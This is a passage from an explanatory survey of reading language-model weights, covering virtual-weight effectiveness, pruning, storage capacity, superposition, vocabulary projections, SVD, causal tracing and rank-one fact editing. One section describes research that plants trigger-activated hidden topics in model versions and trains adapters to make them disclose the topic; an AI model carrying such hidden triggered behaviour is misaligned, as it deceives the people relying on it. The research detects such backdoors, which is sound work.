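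The dimensions also show how widely a single parameter is shared. One entry of the unembedding matrix contributes to every virtual weight that leads to its token's logit. There are 29,696 of these: 5,120 directly from tokens and positions, 4,096 from features and 20,480 through the four heads. Gradient descent can't adjust the entry to change one of these virtual weights without changing the others.

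In the main example of this problem, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" with "E" after the token "IN". "E" is not the top-ranked token on any of the model's three paths. " Mrs" ranks highest on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model still predicts "E" because all three paths raise it somewhat. The largest direct link from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. If training had set each virtual weight separately, there would have been no reason to make this one large.

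### Why the size of a weight is a poor guide

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It is an estimate of the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance weights every token by its probability $p$. A weight that raised all logits equally would have an effectiveness of zero, because softmax would cancel the change. If the weight leads to a single logit $j$, and $s$ is the activation of the unit it starts from, the formula becomes

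$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

A weight's size is only one factor in its effect. For example, one weight may be 2 and lead to a token with a probability of one in a million, while another is 0.5 and leads to a token with a probability of 20%. If their sources are equally active, the smaller weight changes its token's probability about 10,000 times as much.

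Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one ablates the weight. If the weight leads to the logit of token $j$ and the token that actually comes next is $t$, ablation changes the loss by

$$\Delta\ell=\log\left(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\right)+\begin{cases}sw&\text{if } j=t\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a positive weight, the first term is always negative, because removing the weight shifts probability from $j$ to the other tokens. Only the second term can make the weight helpful, and it applies only when $j$ is the correct token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight linking "IN" to "utions" does a little harm every time "IN" occurs. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and finding which effect was larger required averaging over as many as a billion tokens.

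The "utions" link is the largest from "IN", but it is about a thousandth as effective as the best links. When Turner and colleagues sorted the links by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case endings that make sense. The links also vary much less in size than in effectiveness. The median link from "IN" is a third the size of the largest, but its effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the maximum.

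A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it is helpful. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and those weights are helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

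A third feature fires on line breaks in lists of code declarations. Input through attention from nearby code, such as "public" and ");", makes it fire. Its largest input weights come from positions in the text, but the same positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Spaces and tabs receive about as much input from nearby code as line breaks do, but large negative weights from those tokens keep the feature off. Someone who read only the largest positive weights would misread this feature, perhaps as a detector of position in the document.

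Across the whole model, the least effective weights have almost no effect on the loss, and those in the middle range are a mix of helpful and harmful. Among the most effective weights in their sample of 1,111, Turner and colleagues found only helpful ones. Within each kind of link, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training creates strong pressure to correct a harmful weight with a large effect, but little pressure to correct one that barely affects the output.

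### How much is left after pruning

Removing ineffective weights barely raises the model's loss. The loss on new text is 3.38 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly. Removing the least effective 45% of the virtual weights raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by 0.01, and removing 85% by 0.07. Pruning the weights by size instead raised the loss far more.

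But 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues pruned to 1%, about the original number, the model was badly damaged.

They also estimated how many weights are helpful, using a random sample of 7,765. Of these, 47.6% had a positive average effect. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the weights with clearly positive effects still made up tens of percent of the sample, which would mean a one-layer model has tens of millions of helpful weights.

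However, about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% account for 99%. Covering 90% would mean examining about 8 million weights, less than three times the original parameter count. These totals come from ablating weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage than the totals indicate.

Interference therefore accounts for some of the density, but not most of it. In the same sample, the helpful weights did about 13 times as much good as the harmful ones did harm. Removing all the interference would still leave far too many weights to read.

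### How full are the weights?

The pressure to share weights depends on how much a model has to store. Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on invented data whose information content they know exactly.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives an early estimate of how much knowledge each parameter stores. They trained GPT-2 and other designs on biographies of invented people, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date carries about 16 bits. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birth date took up the capacity of about eight parameters. With 100 exposures, the figure was 1 bit. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits lost nothing, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that models store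 knowledge very compactly across all their layers. Models without MLP layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so the figure doesn't show which parts hold the facts.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained small GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, which can only be memorized because they contain no pattern. The models stored about 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added very little. These are lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible weights.

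Newer estimates of storage capacity vary with the set-up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer transformers that memorized random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports lower bounds of up to 2.00 bits per parameter for small matrices added to trained language models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the earlier work as a range of 2 to 4 bits, which excludes Song and Ye's result.

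Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts and found that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. That result leaves out the embedding table, which gains a row for every new entity. In their largest experiment, the rest of the model had 4,617 parameters and the facts came to about 700,000 bits, or about 150 bits for each of those parameters. A 32-bit number can't hold that much, so most of the information must be in the embeddings. When they count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter in their six largest experiments, close to the 2024 estimate.

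Real training text is far larger than any of these capacities. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 0.05% of that text. They suggest that once a model can no longer memorize examples one by one, it has to share information between them, and so begins to generalize.

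There is some direct evidence that facts share weights. Basareh and colleagues also trained models on facts that come in pairs, such as "a is a sibling of b" and "b is a sibling of a". With 360 or more facts, these models needed less width than models trained on the same number of unrelated facts. The weights that produce one fact in a pair presumably help to produce the other, so there may be no weights that produce only one of them.

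The capacity measurements show that a fully trained model has little room to spare, so using separate weights for each fact would waste space when the facts have something in common. High capacity doesn't prove that a model uses superposition, because a perfectly readable table that reserved eight parameters for each birth date would also store 2 bits per parameter.

### Superposition or the wrong units?

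Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from superposition and how much from their own choice of units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP layer's output after the output matrix, where the coordinates have no special role. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neuron activations before that matrix were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those output coordinates. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form, as in "The parents are", when everything else in the MLP layers was fixed at its average. Circuits made of learned features need about the same number of units.

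Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, including groups for "Texas" and for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of their 50 questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Still, they admit that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

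Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. On this account, a neuron starts with one pattern and branches out into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final mixture would think it arbitrary. Counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable. Part of the difference comes from better tools, and Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

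When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that most neurons have a single dominant function when they fire strongly, though they also found some that are genuinely polysemantic.

Even if nearly every neuron had one clear function, the weights between neurons could still be hard to interpret. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons writing to a residual stream with 12,288 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap, and so do the virtual weights that connect them to later neurons. The link from "IN" to "utions" is an example, since it runs from one token to another and involves no neurons or learned features that researchers could have chosen badly.

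The many helpful weights left over in the one-layer model suggest instead that the units are poorly chosen. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and another 1,000 begin them. The rule that a new word follows the end of the last one then takes a million links between tokens, all of them helpful. With one unit for each group, it takes a single link. Turner and colleagues suspect that their model would look much simpler in such units. To find the right units, they propose testing whether the vast majority of weights could be discarded as ineffective or harmful. Neither of their two scores scales easily to the largest models, so applying the test there would require approximations that take less computation.

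## Can associations be read directly from the weights?

Turner and colleagues built on a method that Elhage and colleagues set out in 2021 when they multiplied out the links in their one-layer model. The method multiplies the weight matrices along a path through the model that has tokens at both ends. Each entry of the product links one token to another, and a person can read it without running the model on any text. This works exactly in the smallest transformers, but larger ones need approximations, which researchers have to check against what the model does on real text.

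### Token-pair tables and skip-trigrams

The simplest case is a transformer with no layers at all. It embeds the current token $t$ and unembeds the result straight away:

$$\text{logits}=W_U W_E[t]$$

The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with one entry for each pair of current and next tokens. This model has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can learn is how often each token follows another. The entry from "Barack" to "Obama" should be large because "Obama" often follows "Barack". Larger transformers also contain this table, as their direct path, where it fills in pairs that the other parts don't cover.

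A single attention layer, without an MLP layer, adds one term for each head $h$ (leaving out normalization and positions):

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E[t_i] + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} a^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E[t_j]$$

Each head therefore has two tables. The attention table, $W_E^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K W_E$, scores how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one. The copying table, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, lists how much an attended earlier token adds to the logit of each possible next token. Together the tables link an earlier token, the current token and the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this link a skip-trigram because other text can stand between the earlier token and the current one.

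In one example, the tokenizer has a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" after an opening quotation mark. In some heads, the attention table has a large entry between "R" and an earlier " Ralph", and the copying table has a large entry from " Ralph" to "alph". These heads help the model complete the name after "R" if " Ralph" appeared earlier. Another skip-trigram links "Israel" and "K" to "nes", and interpreting it requires knowing that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Copying is the most common pattern. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly raise the probability of the tokens they attend to.

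The tables also explain why a head that helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must raise "keep in bay" too. Suppose the head puts 0.9 of its attention on "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its copying table has an entry of 3 from "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". It then adds 2.7 to the logits for "mind" and "bay" in both contexts. Neither table has an entry that pairs "in" with "bay", so this head alone can't correct the mistake.

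Even here, there are limits to what can be read from the weights. Each copying table has billions of entries, and the largest ones are not always the ones that matter. An entry can also be zero because another head already does the same job. Elhage and colleagues compare the tables to a huge database. How they work is fully understood, but they contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

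Elhage and colleagues had little success with MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had already proposed a way to read them. They started from the layer's sum over neurons, here without biases:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

The keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ are the neurons' input rows and output columns, and $f$ is the nonlinear function. This is almost the formula for a key-value memory, an older type of network that compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted mixture of stored values. The only difference is the older network's use of softmax, which makes the weights in the mixture add up to one. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and that its value holds a prediction of what comes next.

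"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 65,536 feed-forward neurons. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, graduate students looked at the 25 training passages that activated it most and searched for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted a pattern. In the lower layers, a neuron's passages often just ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

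For the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix and took the top-scoring token. They checked whether this token followed the passage with the highest activation. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. In one of the best cases, a neuron in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" is the next word in 92% of its 50 strongest passages, as in "owing in large part".

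The results support the proposal, but the word "memory" implies a neater arrangement than they show. Keys matched several patterns each, so a neuron does not hold just one memory. Even in the upper layers, more than 96% of the values failed the next-token test. A typical input also activates hundreds of neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's output differed from the top token of every value in the layer. Only the values were read directly from the weights, because the keys' patterns came from searching text.

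In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement that a value predict the exact next token. A neuron adds its activation times $W_U v_i$ to the logits. If the entry for "coffee" in $W_U v_i$ is 1.5 and the activation is 2, the neuron adds 3 to the logit for "coffee", which multiplies the odds of "coffee" against an unaffected token by about 20. The activation depends on the input, but $W_U v_i$ doesn't, so we can read its ranking of tokens from the weights alone. The top-ranked tokens for one GPT-2 neuron include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

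Graduate students examined the top 30 tokens for 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2, looking for concepts shared by at least four tokens. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the tokens fitted a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The random-vector results are a reason for caution, since people apparently find a theme for about a fifth of the words on a meaningless list. But Geva and colleagues also used the lists to choose just 10 values in GPT-2, and strengthening them reduced the model's toxic output by almost half.

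Later work has kept the formula but questioned what the neurons store. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found these memories almost as easy to interpret as the features researchers get by training a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split up activations. *Darkness Visible* (2026) looked for fact-storing neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer and instead found neurons that route the computation, 27 of which it names. This result covers only one layer of one small model, and the paper cites evidence that MLP layers in the middle of a model do help to recall facts.

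### Projecting every parameter onto the vocabulary

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method from values to all the main weights of a deep model:

| Weights | Reading in tokens |
|---|---|
| A neuron's input row $k$ | $W_E^{\top}k$ |
| A neuron's output column $v$ | $W_U v$ |
| A head's query-key product | $W_E^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K W_E$ |
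| A head's value-output product | $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ |

The last two rows are the tables from the one-layer model, now applied at any depth. The justification is that if the residual stream is readable in tokens at every layer, then so are the weights that read from it. For a key, one can write

$$k\cdot x=\big((W_U^{+})^{\top}k\big)\cdot(W_U x)$$

where $W_U^{+}$ is a matrix that undoes $W_U$. This is exact, but Dar and colleagues found that the few largest entries of $(W_U^{+})^{\top}k$ represent the key poorly, and people can't read all 50,000. They therefore used $W_U k$ instead, which is the same as $W_E^{\top}k$ in GPT-2 because the two matrices are transposes of each other. The version that people can read is thus an approximation of the one that the algebra guarantees.

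Among GPT-2 medium's 384 heads, Dar and colleagues picked out some whose strongest token pairs concern gender, geography or parts of words. They also showed neurons whose key and value lists share a topic, such as months or organs. These examples come from a small minority, since only about 5% of neurons have key and value lists that share at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the reading failed, because a neuron that turns "France" into "Paris" should have different lists, but the success rate for ordinary neurons remains unknown.

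In a test across two models, Dar and colleagues used the vocabulary to translate activations from GPT-2 medium into the coordinates of the smaller GPT-2, whose last layers they had trained to classify film reviews. The combined model reached about 70% accuracy in 3 of 11 attempts and did no better than guessing in the other 8.

### Scoring attention heads for a relation

Instead of looking through a table for patterns, one can ask whether it contains a particular relation. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, did this for 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B. They computed the copying table $M=W_U W_O W_V W_E$ of every head. For a list $D_R$ of word pairs such as (France, Paris), the head's score is the share of pairs whose second word is among the $k$ largest entries for the first:

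$$\phi_R(M)=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf{1}\big[t\in\text{top-}k(M_s)\big]$$

For most relations $k$ was 10, or 25 in the Llama models because of their larger vocabulary. If a head has the right capital among its top 10 tokens for 20 out of 50 countries, it scores 0.4. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as carrying out a relation if it scored at least 0.15.

They then ran the models on sentences such as "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with the scores from these runs at 0.85 for country to capital, but only about 0.45 for linking a work to a location. For the last letter of a word, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the rest of the sentence, so some heads seem to do different things in different contexts.

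A harder test was to remove the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 of them, and give the model prompts such as "The capital of France is". These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Intact model | Without relation heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% |
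| Object to category | 78% | 39% | 68% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Without its country-to-capital heads, the model still got 90% on tasks that use other relations, so removing them had not broken it altogether. But removing the heads for comparatives ("fast" to "faster") also lowered accuracy on other tasks, from 92% to 63%. In the Llama models the drops were often smaller, though in 9 of 11 relations they were larger than in the control experiments.

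This is the best evidence so far that attention weights can themselves turn "France" into "Paris", one of the three routes that the equations allow. It doesn't exclude the other two, because removing a head removes everything it carries, and the same heads might also bring the country's name to the last position, where an MLP layer could use it. Many heads also carry out the same relation to different degrees, so the association is not in one place.

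Elhelo and Geva also read heads without choosing a relation first. For each head, they took the 30 tokens whose embeddings it lengthens most, measured by $\lVert W_O W_V e_t\rVert/\lVert e_t\rVert$ for a token's embedding $e_t$, and gave GPT-4o the top five outputs for each token. GPT-4o described a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with it about whether there was a pattern. One head maps a period of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". The method can only describe relations between single tokens. It also doesn't show when a head would copy something, because it leaves out the query and key weights.

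### Singular vectors

The readings above take each neuron or head as it is. Singular value decomposition (SVD) looks for better pieces inside a matrix. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the direction $v_i$ and writes the direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions. Researchers have known since 2022 that the tokens nearest to such a direction often share a theme. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) uses these pieces as detectors and effectors in the MLP layers of GPT-2 models, and reports that this method finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train another network. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) uses singular directions to separate independent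 computations inside a single head or MLP layer.

The right angles are also the method's weakness, because features in superposition have directions that are not at right angles to each other. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in a plane, the matrix of their directions has two singular values, both $\sqrt{1.5}$. Because these are equal, any rotation of the singular directions gives an equally valid decomposition, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. The decomposition also has at most two pieces, so they can't match the three features one to one.

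Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, try to improve on decomposing the whole matrix by cutting it into blocks of columns and decomposing each block separately. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the average writing direction from a block captured about 12% more of the MLP layer's output (by squared length) than a random direction did. For directions from the whole matrix, the figure was 1.5%. This comparison favours the blocks. The default settings give 36 directions per MLP matrix, and if these are at right angles, their shares can't average more than 2.8%. But blocks can produce nearly the same direction many times, and each copy counts towards the average. The blocks also depend on the order of the neurons, which can be shuffled without changing what the model computes.

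### Splitting one neuron into several lists

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, return to single neurons and assume that each one mixes several concepts. They look for directions close to the neuron's weight vector $w$ that affect only a small set of tokens. Their measure of this is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the scores after rescaling them to mean 0 and variance 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 1% of tokens score one and the rest score zero, it is about 98. The method rotates $w$ into a new vector $v$ that minimizes

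$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(W_U v)\big)+1-\cos(w,v)$$

The first term rewards a short list of strongly affected tokens, and the rest keeps $v$ close to the neuron. After each search, the method hides the tokens it just found and starts again, 50 times in all. It finds these directions without using any text.

To check the directions, an LLM described each one from its top tokens and from passages that matched it. It then wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A direction passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the matching texts. In two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, 46–71% of directions passed, compared with 34–49% of sparse autoencoder features described in the same way and 17–25% by chance.

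Avrahamy and colleagues also tried the plain method on Gemma-2, taking the top tokens of the neuron's own vector, hiding them, and taking the next ones. It did no better than chance. This result challenges the decade-old habit of trusting coherent word lists, at least for language model neurons, because a list can look meaningful without showing what activates the neuron. The new method is also biased, since it can only find concepts that show up as a small set of tokens.

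### Why reading gets harder in early layers and with depth

A projection onto the vocabulary gives only the direct effect of a weight on the logits. In an early layer, most of what a neuron writes has its effect through later layers, and these may transform it into something else. Manvi and Tajreen measured how much this matters in Gemma-2-2B. They added each writing direction $u$ to the residual stream and compared the change in the final logits with the prediction $W_U u$. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two put the whole vocabulary in the same order:

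| Layer | MLP directions | Attention directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the first six layers, the vocabulary reading of an MLP direction barely correlates with the direction's overall effect. The reading is nearly right in the last layer, where only a normalization step separates the MLP layer from the unembedding. The correlation is lower for the last attention layer, possibly because an MLP layer follows it. These correlations cover the entire vocabulary, so an early direction might still promote the few tokens at the top of its list. But other methods also work less well in early layers. GPT-4o found patterns in only 20–60% of the early attention heads that Elhelo and Geva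 examined, compared with 60–96% in the middle and upper layers.

Nonlinear functions cause a different problem, because the effect of one input can depend on another. Multiplying the weights of the France neuron from the first example gives a link of strength 1 from "France" to "Paris", but "France" has no effect in that example unless "capital of" is also present. A table could list every pair of input tokens with every output token, but it would have about 127 trillion entries for GPT-3's vocabulary, and many neurons respond to more than two things.

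Depth makes reading harder even without MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues found this in two-layer models, where some heads complete repeated sequences. Suppose "Harry Potter" occurred earlier in the text and the current token is "Harry". A first-layer head has already copied "Harry" to the position of "Potter". A second-layer head, called an induction head, looks for positions that carry a copy of the current token, finds "Potter" and copies it. This works even for repeated sequences of random tokens. The second head's own attention table doesn't show the mechanism, which appears only in the longer product

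$$W_E^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,(W_O'W_V')\,W_E$$

where the primed matrices belong to the first head. One therefore has to know which heads to multiply together. With attention shares held fixed, two layers of 12 heads have 169 paths from the input tokens to the logits: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through two. In the small model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the paths through two heads mattered little. But a model with GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads would have about $10^{190}$ paths even without its MLP layers, and no one can list them to find out which ones matter.

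### Training a model to describe changes to its weights

A change to the weights can be easier to read than the weights themselves, because subtracting the old weights removes what the model had already learned. When Dar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, they projected the change in its weights onto the vocabulary and often found words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These words appeared in the changes to query, key and value matrices and to MLP input weights, but not in the changes to the matrices that write to the residual stream.

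Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained the model to give such descriptions itself. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each with a small set of changes that caused it to bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, whenever a prompt began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a further set of small matrices added to the weights, on 4,660 of these versions to make each version name its topic when asked what it had been trained on.

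On the 100 versions held back for testing, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, though the prompts didn't contain the code. Answers to the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code. A second adapter, trained on versions that had learned from 100 news stories about one event, scored 4.22 at summarizing the event in a headline.

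But neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as with no adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data. They also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, and these got none of the 100 codes right in any of five models. They tentatively suggest that an adapter can set off the hidden behaviour and report the result, whereas finding the code would require working backwards through the weights that detect it.

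If that is right, the adapter may not read the weights. It runs inside the changed model and has access to the activations that the changes produce, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether it uses the weights or those activations. Its answers also describe the change as a whole, so a researcher can't learn from them which changed weights hold the topic and which detect the code.

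## Where in the weights is a fact stored?

Researchers who read candidate associations from a weight matrix must then check which ones the model uses. They can also start with a fact that the model gets right and search for the weights that produce it. Most studies that take this second approach use facts made up of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. The first of these studies used models released between 2018 and 2021, and early studies gave simpler answers than later ones.

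### Causal tracing

The best-known search method is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt with "Seattle", and the researcher records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls, because the model has lost much of the information about the subject.
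3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but at one position and one layer the researcher puts back the vector from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The score of that vector, called its indirect effect, is the probability that comes back:

$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt helped, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. More surprisingly, restoring vectors at the last token of the subject also helped. Restoring the layer 15 vector there recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

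Meng and colleagues then restored only the outputs of MLP layers, or only those of attention layers. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLP layers recovered 6.6 points, and restoring ten attention layers recovered 1.6. They also tried restoring a vector while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers then no longer helped. Holding the attention outputs instead had no comparable effect. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a subject and output its attributes, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

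They found a similar pattern in models of up to 20 billion parameters, although attention in the first layers seemed to matter more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports that even in a two-layer toy model, tracing gives the first MLP layer a higher score than the second.

This location is still coarse, because ten MLP layers of GPT-2 XL contain about 200 million weights. Tracing also measures activations, so it can show where information about the Space Needle is present but not which weights put it there.

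### Overwriting a fact with a rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues tested whether the MLP weights hold the fact by trying to overwrite it. They treated the output matrix $W$ of one MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. A key here is the whole pattern of neuron activations that a subject produces, and its value is the vector that the layer then adds to the residual stream. This differs from the key-value reading described earlier, in which each neuron has its own key.

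Suppose that $W$ maps a large set of keys, the columns of $K$, to their values, the columns of $V$, with the smallest possible squared error. It then satisfies

$$WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should fit these old pairs as well as possible, but it has to map one key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$:

$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat WK-V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk_*=v_*$$

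The standard method for such problems (Lagrange multipliers) introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$ and gives

$$\hat WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtract the first equation from this one and write $C$ for $KK^{\top}$. What remains is $(\hat W-W)\,C=\Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and therefore

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k_*}$$

where the requirement $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$. The change is a single rank-one piece. It reads the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and writes the difference between the new value and the old one.

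A two-dimensional example shows what this does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key is its own value, and suppose that the key $(1,0)$ should now produce $(0,1)$. Then $\Lambda=(-1,1)$ and

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,0)$ now gives $(0,1)$, as required. The key $(0,1)$ is at right angles to the edited key, so its output doesn't change. But the key $(0.6,0.8)$ overlaps with the edited key, and its output changes from $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(0,1.4)$. In a language model, an edit to France could change the output for Belgium in the same way.

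The matrix $C$ is meant to limit this damage. It records which directions keys usually point in, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Suppose keys tend to have a large first coordinate, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the edited key is $(1,1)$. The key $(1,0)$ would receive half of the change if the identity matrix were used in place of $C$, but it receives 1% with the correct $C$.

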